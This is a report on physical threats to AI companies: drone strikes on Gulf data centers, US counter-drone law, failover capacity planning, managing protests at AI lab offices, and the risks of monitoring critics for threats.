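Further attacks contributed to the delay. In late March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Amazon confirmed the disruption and said many customers were already operating from other parts of the world. On April 1, an Iranian strike reportedly hit the headquarters of Batelco, the Bahraini telecom company that manages AWS systems there, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026).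 Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company. Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) attributes the link to Amazon to one unnamed source quoted by the Financial Times. That link is consistent with AWS's September report of damage to several zones in Bahrain. The damage exceeded what even AWS's multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

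AWS's advice to customers changed quickly. On March 1 it recommended using the other zones in the UAE. One of those had failed by the next morning, so some customers may have moved into it just before it went down. On March 2 AWS recommended restoring backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, and by March 3 it was urging everyone with workloads in the Middle East to move them out.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers eventually resumed work elsewhere, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Some had waited too long or had never made a copy. The database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not move or back up workloads in Bahrain, and that data held only there had no recovery options. Backups therefore have to be in another region before an attack.

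Amazon waived its March charges in the affected regions at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on macaw.me. That is less than 0.1 percent of the $220 billion Amazon planned to invest in 2026. A small business that lost its only customer records would be much worse off.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military uses AWS, including to run a version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. A data center's customers can therefore make it a target, so a landlord has reason to ask prospective tenants about military work before signing a lease.

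On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 more companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. It said it would hit one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran after 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. Amazon was not among the 18, yet the reported strike on its Bahrain operation came the next day, so a company's absence from such a list does not mean it is safe.

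A few days later, an IRGC video threatened Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, G42 and others are building. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the threat was conditional on American attacks on Iranian power plants, which the campus's owners could not control.

### What American operators may do about drones

In the United States, a private company generally may not shoot down, jam or take control of a drone, even one above its own roof. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime. It also bans private jamming, which can interfere with other radio signals.

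Until recently, only federal agencies had explicit authority to disable drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense legislation for fiscal year 2026, extended that authority to state and local police and prison agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains that the federal government still controls their counter-drone training, certification and equipment. Police must report serious interventions to the federal government within 48 hours.

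The act does not give data center operators the same authority, but it requires federal agencies to tell Congress whether police can protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how owners might get counter-drone powers. For now, owners can make plans with the police, as Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* notes. An operator should ask whether the local force has any officers trained to counter drones.

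Operators may also get an easier way to keep law-abiding pilots away. A private site currently needs a government sponsor to obtain a flight restriction, according to Venable (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), proposed in May, would let owners of critical infrastructure apply directly. It was open for comment until July 6.

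An applicant would have to describe drone activity over the site, what a drone could damage and how the flight restriction fits into its security plan. The FAA would consider whether the applicant had already taken reasonable steps, such as limiting access on the ground. It would also weigh effects on the surrounding community and take public comments for at least 30 days.

The FAA estimates that restricting drone flights at about 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. The cost is low because a restriction is only a legal boundary, with no physical barrier and no new right for the owner to detect or stop drones. Its main benefit is that law-abiding pilots would stay away, so guards and police could concentrate on the remaining drones.

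The law also limits how operators can detect drones. Cameras, microphones and properly licensed radar raise relatively few problems, but equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretapping law, so an operator should get legal advice before buying it.

### Detection, shelter and moving the work

Even with legal authority, an operator would be unwise to rely mainly on interception. A disabled drone can fall on a road or a house, and equipment that stops a hobbyist's drone may not stop a military one. Drones reached two data centers in the UAE despite the country's military air defenses.

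Detection gives people time to take cover. A drone two miles away arrives in 2 minutes and 40 seconds at 45 miles per hour, and in about one minute at 115 miles per hour, a typical speed for a propeller-driven attack drone. Police are unlikely to arrive in time in either case, but technicians can leave the roof and the equipment yard if they have practiced and know where to go. In a war, operators also need a direct line to government warnings, which may come before the site's own sensors detect anything.

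Staff can shelter in a reinforced room in the middle of the building, but the machines are harder to shelter. The UAE has considered underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but an underground hall still has to send its heat to the surface and bring in power and fiber. Separate electrical rooms and fire walls between halls are more practical for most sites because they can confine damage to part of a building.

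Even with these protections, a service can keep running after a direct hit only if another site takes over its work, which engineers call failover. That site needs a copy of the data and enough spare machines.

### The price of spare capacity

Suppose a company has two sites, each with 100 units of computing capacity and each running at 70 percent. Together they do 140 units of work. If one site fails, the other can do only 100, so the company loses 40 units, or 29 percent of its work. If both sites run at 50 percent, they do 100 units together, and either site can do all of it if the other fails.

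Keeping spare capacity in case a site is lost leaves equipment idle. If 100 units cost $1 billion, two 100-unit sites running at 50 percent leave $1 billion of equipment idle on an ordinary day, compared with $600 million at 70 percent. Running at 70 percent uses 140 units, so a company that would still need all 140 after losing a site has to buy more.

| Design for 140 units of work | Use on an ordinary day | Equipment cost | Work that continues after losing one site |
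|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites of 100 units | 70 percent | $2.0 billion | 71 percent |
| Two sites of 140 units | 50 percent | $2.8 billion | All |
| Three sites of 70 units | 67 percent | $2.1 billion | All |

In general, *n* equal sites can survive the loss of one if each runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. A third site saves $700 million in equipment here, but it also needs its own land, substation, guards and permits. If two sites failed together, as two zones did in the UAE, each of the three would need 140 units for the system to survive, for a total of $4.2 billion. The distance between sites therefore matters as much as their number. Sites 60 miles apart probably will not lose power to the same broken transformer, but they could all be attacked in the same war.

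AI companies can avoid some of this expense because not all their work is urgent. If 40 of the 140 units are training jobs, the two cheaper sites are enough. If one site fails, the other pauses its training and serves all the customers. The training resumes later from checkpoints. This works only if both sites hold the model weights, so the company has another copy to protect from theft.

Customers who plan to rent spare capacity after an attack may not find it. On March 1, AWS warned of longer waits in the UAE's unaffected zones because demand there had risen. Reserving capacity in advance and rehearsing the move is safer. Some customers, such as banks, may also have to keep data within the country, so they need to agree with regulators beforehand on where it can go in an emergency.

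### Effects on neighbors

Backup equipment affects neighbors even if the site never has an emergency, because operators have to test diesel generators regularly, which produces noise and exhaust. The tests are easier to live with if operators give notice and run them one at a time, around midday on weekdays. Spare computing capacity adds to the burden, because the substation and generators have to be big enough for the load a site would take on after a failure elsewhere.

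New substations hum, and they may need power lines across land whose owners gain nothing from the data center. A solid wall around the transformers can protect them and reduce the noise, but residents may dislike how it looks, so its height and finish are worth discussing with them before the utility settles the design.

Flight restrictions would limit what the public can find out about data centers. In comments on the FAA proposal, the ACLU (2026) and other civil-liberties groups named data centers among the private businesses that could qualify for restrictions, and pointed out that journalists use drones to map heat and detect pollution. The proposal would let certain approved flights cross a restricted zone, but only by the quickest practical route, which rules out hovering to take measurements. An operator could reduce the conflict by requesting the smallest zone that covers its exposed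 equipment and paying for independent pollution monitoring with published results.

In a war, a data center's neighbors may also be in danger. When the IRGC threatened the 18 companies, it told their employees to leave work and everyone living within a kilometer to evacuate. A company that receives such a threat should make sure the authorities can warn nearby residents as quickly as it warns its staff.

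## Handling protests at AI company offices

An AI lab's offices are harder to close off than a data center. Many open directly onto a city sidewalk, and visitors often use the same front door as the staff. Campaigners also expect to find the people who make decisions about AI there.

Some offices exist mainly to receive visitors. OpenAI leased about 14,500 square feet on the fifth floor of the Gallup Building in Washington. According to Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), the company designed the space with few desks and many meeting rooms, for visits by lawmakers, regulators and advocacy groups. Students occupied the building's lobby three months after that report.

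A low profile does little to keep protesters away. OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters has no sign outside, and a guard walked an SFGATE columnist back out of the lobby to check in with a QR code. But protesters have been finding the company's offices since 2024.

### Who protested and what happened

Many protests are small and lawful. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that about two dozen people held signs outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco on October 20, 2026, as part of a walkout in 50 US cities. Some crowds support the company. In *Free Fable Protest*, Chintapalli invited developers and AI users to Anthropic's office to oppose federal restrictions on its models, and asked them to stay on public sidewalks and keep the entrances clear.

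The table covers five protests and one security alert.

| Event | What people did | What they wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fasted outside the offices, in one case for 30 days | An end to the race to build superintelligence; at DeepMind, a conditional pause | Unclear |
| OpenAI lockdown, November 21, 2025 | One man allegedly threatened staff | No demand known | Staff stayed inside; police involved |
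| San Francisco march, July 11, 2026 | Hundreds walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A promise from each chief executive to pause if all rivals do | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Washington building, August 10, 2026 | Students occupied the lobby for two hours | For politicians to "Dump Big Tech" | Police arrested 13 |
| OpenAI's Bellevue office, August 14, 2026 | People in pink vests sang in the lobby | A halt to AI expansion | Unclear |
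| Anthropic's headquarters, November 19, 2026 | More than 100 rallied and a few blocked the doors | A ban on AI that builds its own successors | Police arrested four and guarded the door |

It is unclear whether anyone from the companies came out to meet the protesters at any of these events. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days, according to Futurism. Stop The AI Race, which organized the DeepMind protest, says its main request there was for a pause that would apply only if other labs paused too. The hunger strikers later got a partial answer when, by the group's account, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to such a pause. This shows that a company can answer such a request in a sentence or two, though not that the hunger strike changed his mind.

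*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) documents the July march in photographs. That march had the same demand. A specific demand can draw people who would avoid a general protest. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he would not have joined a march whose message was that AI is bad.

The Washington students aimed their campaign at elected officials, so OpenAI could not give them what they wanted. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 activists took part and that an organizer said her friends had chosen to risk arrest. They had just come from a training session on campus organizing (Common Dreams, 2026). Sending someone down to talk might have been courteous, but it probably would not have ended the occupation.

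Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents brought balloons into OpenAI's lobby in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI." The protest drew national attention (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). It would probably have drawn more if a guard had used force against a protester.

The Anthropic protest took place on the day the company's shares began trading. A former Anthropic researcher was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Police arrested only the four people blocking the doors, while others kept holding signs and walking around the building. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, quotes a police lieutenant as saying the four would be ticketed, given a court date and released.

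### Sidewalks, trespass and blocked doors

In the United States, the Constitution protects speech especially strongly on public sidewalks. A city can limit noise and require permits for large marches. But the police may not clear a sidewalk because of the protesters' message, and a company's guards have no authority to clear it at all.

A private company can generally tell people to leave its property. California is a partial exception, because its constitution protects some speech in private places that work like a town square, such as the common areas of a shopping mall. An office lobby is very unlikely to qualify, but a company with a large open plaza should get legal advice before removing protesters from it.

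Ordinary trespass law was enough to deal with the best-documented blockade. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed that day, KQED reported. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the group that it was on private property and could continue protesting on the sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, and police cited them. The chain was then cut off.

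One of them, a retired college teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, and she received a two-week jail sentence. Democracy Now! said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting AI development, but Reichstadter had already spent time in jail in December 2025, accused of violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn may have been the first to serve a sentence for it.

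California's law on interfering with a business applies to people who obstruct the business and refuse to leave when the owner, the owner's representative or the police ask them to. Because the request is part of the offense, a company that skips it weakens any later prosecution. In Washington, police arrested the students for "unlawful entry", the local trespass offense, which carries up to 180 days in jail.

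### Critical-infrastructure laws

Penalties can be far higher at sites that a state classifies as critical infrastructure. More than a dozen states have raised these penalties since the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017. Under Oklahoma's 2017 law, trespassing with intent to impede a facility's operations is a felony, punishable by a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison or both. Damaging the facility carries up to ten years in prison. Courts can fine an organization that conspired with the trespasser ten times as much as an individual.

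Whether such a law covers a data center depends on how it defines critical infrastructure. Oklahoma's original list included refineries, power plants, substations and telephone switching offices, but not data centers. A data center's own substation could still qualify, so a protester might face a felony charge for climbing the fence around the transformers but only a misdemeanor charge for reaching the server building.

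Georgia's domestic terrorism law defines critical infrastructure much more broadly, to include public and private facilities that provide services to the public, including communication and finance. A data center that runs software for banks would probably count, but it's less clear whether one that only trains AI models would. Georgia's law also requires a felony, so a peaceful sit-in should fall outside it. An ordinary research office is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure in either state. Legislatures keep amending these definitions, so operators need to check the current law in each state where they have a site.

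Supporters of these laws argue that ordinary trespass penalties are too weak for places with high voltage or flammable gas, where a trespasser could be killed or could cut off power to a hospital. Civil-liberties groups reply that sabotage and vandalism were already crimes and that a vague word like "impede" can turn a sit-in into a felony. They also worry that organizations will cancel lawful protests for fear of heavy fines over what one participant might do. The safety argument justifies severe penalties for damaging dangerous or essential equipment, but it is a poor reason to imprison someone for sitting in front of a gate.

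### Preparing the building and the people

A company often knows about a protest in advance because organizers need to tell people where to go. Stop The AI Race, for example, put its July march on a public registration page. A notice like this is enough for a company to start planning without monitoring campaigners' personal accounts.

Someone from the company should then contact the organizers and ask, for example, how many people they expect, when they will arrive and leave, who will be in charge on the day, and whether anyone may need medical help. The company can also tell them where its property begins and who will accept a letter. PauseAI US says it plans its protests with the authorities and any on-site security, checks signs for violent imagery, and assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. Police can also talk to organizers. The Seattle Police Department's *Dialogue and Peaceful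 Determination Punctuate Seattle ‘No Kings’ Protest* (2025) describes a team of about ten trained officers who did so before and during a march of tens of thousands. The department was describing its own work, so this is modest evidence that the approach helps.

An agreement with organizers does not bind everyone who turns up. PauseAI US says Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law at protests. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Stop AI said it had removed Reichstadter in 2025. But in November police arrested him and others at the Anthropic protest, where Stop AI members were demonstrating. The company therefore also needs a plan for protesters who are not part of any agreement.

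Guards need to know exactly where the company's property ends, because a mistake of a few feet could lead them to order people off public land. A surveyor can establish the line, and the company can mark it with paint or metal studs.

The lobby should have a guard or receptionist, and a locked door or turnstiles should separate it from the work areas. That way, protesters who get into the lobby cannot reach anyone's desk, and the company has time to talk to them. In a shared building, the tenant and landlord should agree beforehand on who can ask people to leave. For example, OpenAI's Washington office is on the fifth floor, so OpenAI may not have controlled the lobby that the students occupied.

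Staff also need a way out other than the main entrance. American building codes commonly require 0.2 inches of exit width per person, so a building with 800 people needs 160 inches, or five doors that each open to 32 inches. The codes generally allow a single exit to provide up to half of that width. If protesters chained an entrance that size, evacuating through the remaining doors would take about twice as long. Security should check that those doors work and lead away from the crowd, and should tell staff before the protest which ones to use.

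Finally, the company should name one person to receive demands. This person should be able to accept a letter, say who will read it and promise a reply by a certain date, but does not have to negotiate. A communications or policy manager with a work phone number would do. It should not be a guard, who may later have to ask the same people to leave. During a hunger strike, the contact should also check on the strikers every day and know when to call an ambulance, even if the company does not intend to meet their demands.

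### Warnings and when to call the police

The response should depend on what people are doing, however much the company dislikes their message.

| What is happening | What the company does | When to call the police |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and chanting on the sidewalk | Keeps the doors working and sends someone to accept a letter | Not needed |
| A peaceful group in the lobby | Locks the inner doors and asks the group to move outside | If the group refuses a clear deadline |
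| People sitting in front of one door | Sends staff to other exits and asks the group to move | If the group refuses, or the other exits become unsafe |
| A chained exit with people inside | Opens the other exits and gets the chain off | Immediately |
| Someone forcing a way into work areas | Moves staff away and locks doors | Immediately |
| A threat, a weapon or an assault | Shelters or evacuates staff | Immediately |

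Warnings should become more formal in stages. A guard might first point out the property line and the nearest place where the protest can continue. If nobody moves, a manager with authority over the building asks the group to leave, gives a deadline and says that the company will call the police if people stay. Officers can then repeat the order before they arrest anyone. A colleague should write down the time and exact words of each warning.

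Warnings also give people who do not want to be arrested a chance to leave. The police arrested 13 of the more than 30 people who joined the Washington protest. Guards should not try to drag away those who remain, because they could injure someone and the company would have trouble explaining any video of it.

A request to the police should describe what the protesters are doing and any danger to people. "Four people have chained the main exit and 200 staff are inside" helps officers more than "anti-AI extremists are attacking us", and it is less likely to bring an armed response to a sit-in.

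Within a week or so, the company should go over the protest with the guards, the landlord and, if they are willing, the organizers. The review should cover whether every exit worked, how long each stage took, whether anyone was hurt and whether the promised reply went out. At the review, the company should also set a date for deleting footage of people who did nothing unlawful.

### Overreaction and underreaction

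Guards at OpenAI's headquarters have had good reason to be nervous about strangers at the entrance since a man struck the building's glass doors in April 2026. But if they treat every crowd as an attack, they will call the police on peaceful protesters carrying balloons and lose the cooperation of organizers who keep their own protests orderly.

Arrests can also give protesters the publicity they want. The three Stop AI members charged over the OpenAI blockades admitted what they had done, and they told KQED they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. The defense had Altman served with a subpoena while he was onstage at a San Francisco theater, and Kaufmyn later gave Democracy Now! an interview from jail. The prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, but a company can avoid calling the police when asking protesters to move would work.

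Underreacting is also dangerous. Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024, so the company had ample reason to expect another blockade by the time protesters chained the doors in February 2025. That blockade was less dangerous because the offices were empty. On a working day, a guard who waited for the protesters to finish would risk leaving people trapped inside if a fire broke out.

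Punishment may not stop a committed protester. In December 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, and police arrested him there the next day for allegedly violating the stay-away order. Less than a year later, he was in handcuffs again at Anthropic. A company facing protesters like him is better off planning to reopen quickly than relying on the courts to keep them away.

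OpenAI's November 2025 lockdown was a reasonable response to a more serious warning. Just before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices, WIRED reported. According to a police radio recording, he might have bought weapons and planned to target other OpenAI locations. OpenAI sent its San Francisco staff three pictures of the man and told them to stay inside, take off their badges when leaving, and avoid wearing the company logo. Later, a senior member of the security team said there was no sign of an active threat. The precautions were temporary and concerned one named person, so they were justified even if he never intended to come.

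The suspect was a co-founder of Stop AI, which said it had expelled him that week for assaulting another member and renouncing nonviolence. The group said it had told the police it was worried about him and had taken steps to alert security at the major AI companies, though it said it knew of no specific threat. In April 2026 Fortune reported that he was still missing. Nine months before the lockdown, members of the group had chained OpenAI's doors shut. A security team that had dismissed everyone in Stop AI as an enemy might have ignored the group's warning, so a company needs a contact whom even its most disruptive critics can reach.

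## Monitoring critics for threats

Stop AI's warning about its former co-founder and the tip about the alleged White House plot both came from people who knew a suspect. Companies and police also search for threats themselves, and they come across far more critics than attackers.

### Where warnings come from

Some people deliver threats or warnings in person. On April 15, 2026, five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope marked with an executive's name. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a fake name allegedly posted a threat against employees'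 children.

Companies also search for threats online. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to monitor social media, other public sources and the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Private intelligence firms sell similar monitoring, with alerts about protests, crimes and accidents. Industry groups pass warnings between companies, and the FBI keeps in touch with some operators.

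Police share much of their intelligence through fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal police work together. The United States has 80 of them, most set up in the decade after the September 11 attacks. Their focus expanded from terrorism to all crimes and then to all hazards, according to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses*, a 2022 report from the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties research institute. In a 2017 federal survey, 94 percent of the centers ranked counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialized in it. Some centers include representatives of private companies.

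AI companies may soon receive more of this intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure because so many other essential sectors now depend on it. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the designation would let companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources expect that it would mainly increase surveillance of critics. That is only a prediction, but the fusion centers' existing bulletins give some reason to take it seriously.

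### The Philadelphia bulletin

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent police agencies around the country a bulletin warning that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* reports that the analysts also acknowledged "a lack of specific information" about any plan to attack one in the Philadelphia area.

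The region had roughly 16 data centers, and developers had proposed three more. The bulletin listed four possible signs of a growing short-term threat:

- more disruptive protest and other activity protected by the First Amendment;
- small acts of vandalism;
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centers;
- extensive criticism of higher utility bills.

Only vandalism is necessarily a crime. The bulletin's evidence was also thin. It cited an anonymous internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centers and an unsigned post on an anarchist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The post, which appeared next to a drawing of an old computer stuck with arrows, named no target.

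The bulletin's most specific item concerned a Facebook meme about feeling morally obligated to sabotage data centers. Commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target", according to the bulletin. Because they named a place, police had good reason to find out who they were and whether any of them had done more than talk. Police could have done this without monitoring people who complain about their electricity bills.

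Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, replied that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. The department added that the center respects the right to peaceful advocacy. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, said the bulletin presented "legitimate, popular political concerns" as a source of something more sinister, and feared closer police scrutiny would discourage people from speaking.

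Gripp is right that the bulletin accuses no one of a crime, but he did not explain why complaints about bills would indicate a greater risk of violence. An officer who reads the list before a public hearing may treat an angry ratepayer as a warning sign. The general concern about violence was reasonable, since the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco followed within about four months. But those attackers went to people's homes, and the bulletin's list would not have helped anyone distinguish them from other opponents.

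Pennsylvania has made this mistake before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologized because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm that produced alarming reports on groups including anti-fracking activists. The problem also extends beyond AI. Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) describes a California bulletin, obtained by 404 Media, about opponents of Flock's surveillance cameras. The bulletin reported "no specific and credible threats" but listed media presence and speakers who refuse to yield the podium among the public safety risks.

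### The documents on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers. Its article, *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, describes a new category of threat. Analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find that term in any public DHS or FBI guide to extremism.

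The category covers people with little in common. The New York assessment discusses the Zizians, a small group with an obsessive ideology about AI. Prosecutors have charged three members with murder, so police have good reason to investigate the group. But the analysts also warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the trial, including the belief that people must make a godlike AI comply with human morality or face disaster. Some AI industry leaders hold a milder version of that belief.

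Other documents were too vague to help an operator. A fusion center in Western Pennsylvania warned that states, criminals and extremists "may target US data centers", which gives a guard nothing to look for. A Virginia bulletin warned that anti-government extremists might be scouting technology sites. Critics pointed out that the conduct the bulletin treated as suspicious, such as taking photographs, observing security and attending demonstrations, is common at lawful protests, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*.

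The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence, federal crimes, or crimes that threaten national security. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, said police have long treated protest, or simply strong opinions, as a step toward violence. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* also quotes his objection to suspicious activity reports, which police and companies file about odd behavior. He called them "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe something vague or innocent, and officers can read their own biases into them.

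Federal policy may make this worse. WIRED links the documents to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025, and says it directs the Justice Department to target people with anti-American, anti-Christian or anti-capitalist beliefs. The memorandum is somewhat narrower, because it describes those views as common motives for political violence. But if police look for these motives before any violence occurs, most of the people they find will never hurt anyone. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues that the memorandum has turned cooperation between federal and local police against the administration's opponents.

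### What companies collect themselves

Anthropic's monitoring is the best documented of any AI lab's, partly because the company has advertised for people to do it. Rivals that publish less may monitor just as much. Anthropic's job posting *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a role tracking threats that include terrorism, crime, "activism" and foreign states' targeting of AI companies. A separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. Tracking "activism" could mean only knowing when a march will block the street, but an analyst could also read it as permission to follow campaigners.

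In an earlier article for The American Prospect, Boguslaw describes an interview in which Anthropic security managers explained how they use alerts from the company Samdesk. While an executive was visiting a major city, Samdesk gave them about an hour's notice that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time. They took the executive by another route to the hotel's service entrance. They needed only the protest's time and place to avoid it, not the identities of the protesters.

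Anthropic also tracks individuals, and told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow concerning behavior over time. According to the newspaper, security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. This suggests the process can identify some people who go on to be involved in such incidents. Judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many people it tracks in total, including those who never are.

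Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, which is a loaded label, since preventing an attack always means acting before it happens. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. In his stronger example, a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but would not give them the messages, citing its own policy.

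Police did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and someone died. He also warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people whom police should not be targeting. A statement about a named person and a gun was worth reporting, but Anthropic withheld the exact words, so police could not judge for themselves how serious it was.

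Monitoring in the energy industry has gone much further. During the Dakota Access pipeline protests in 2016, the pipeline company's security contractor, TigerSwan, infiltrated protest groups and compiled detailed files on individuals. TigerSwan called the protests an "insurgency" in reports it shared with police, according to the Brennan Center. In Oregon, activists alleged in a lawsuit that the energy company Pembina had paid for an entire unit in a sheriff's office while seeking to build a pipeline in the state. Nothing comparable has come to light at an AI company.

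### Why screening flags mostly harmless people

Even an accurate system for finding dangerous people will mostly flag harmless ones if very few people are dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people criticize AI online and 5 of them would act violently. A filter that catches 80 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 4 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones.

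Suppose a filter screens 100,000 people, five of whom are dangerous. It flags four of the five and misses the other. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,995 people who are not dangerous, or about 1,000 people. Anyone it flags therefore has a 4 in 1,004 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.4 percent. If checking each flagged person takes ten hours, the work would occupy five full-time investigators for about a year.

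| Who is screened | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 critics | About 1,000 | 4 | 0.4 percent |
| The same, with a filter that catches every dangerous person | About 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 percent |
| The same as the first, with one-tenth the false alarms | About 100 | 4 | 4 percent |
| 200 people reported for specific acts, 3 of them dangerous | About 2 | About 2 | About half |

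Starting with a smaller group in which dangerous people are more common improves the result most. Cutting false alarms also helps a great deal, but catching more of the dangerous people makes little difference. The smaller group includes only people someone has reported, so it misses 2 of the 5 dangerous people, and the company still needs guards and locks.

The example's rate of 5 violent people in every 100,000 is probably far too high. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* cites a Gallup survey from May 2026 in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. That is roughly 190 million adults. At the example's rate, more than 9,000 of them would be attackers, but there have been only a handful of recorded attacks so far. With a lower rate, a larger share of alarms would be false.

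By the same reasoning, the Philadelphia list is flawed because a warning sign is useful only if it is more common among attackers than among everyone else. Complaining about utility bills is very common among peaceful opponents, and nothing suggests that attackers do it more, so it doesn't help identify who is dangerous. Buying a weapon after naming a target is a much better sign because it is rare among peaceful people.

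### Assessing conduct

Threat assessment means judging from a person's conduct and circumstances whether they are moving toward violence. It starts with a specific report about someone rather than a search through everyone who holds a particular opinion. Assessors also distinguish between making a threat and posing one. The US Secret Service studied 83 people who attacked or tried to attack prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth were known to have sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand.

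Another Anthropic job posting outlines how the company applies the method: staff sort reports by urgency, look for patterns of concerning behavior and signs of escalation, weigh mitigating factors, and decide how to manage each case. In practice, a security team could work through five steps:

1. Decide at once whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, call the police and warn the person at risk.
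2. Establish the facts. Record the exact words, and find out whether the person has named a target, looked for an address, obtained a weapon or visited the site.
3. Look at the pattern. Repeated approaches or new preparations suggest escalation, while an apology, support from family or a lack of means may lower the concern.
4. Choose the mildest response that deals with the risk, such as a conversation, help through relatives, a ban from the building or a report to police.
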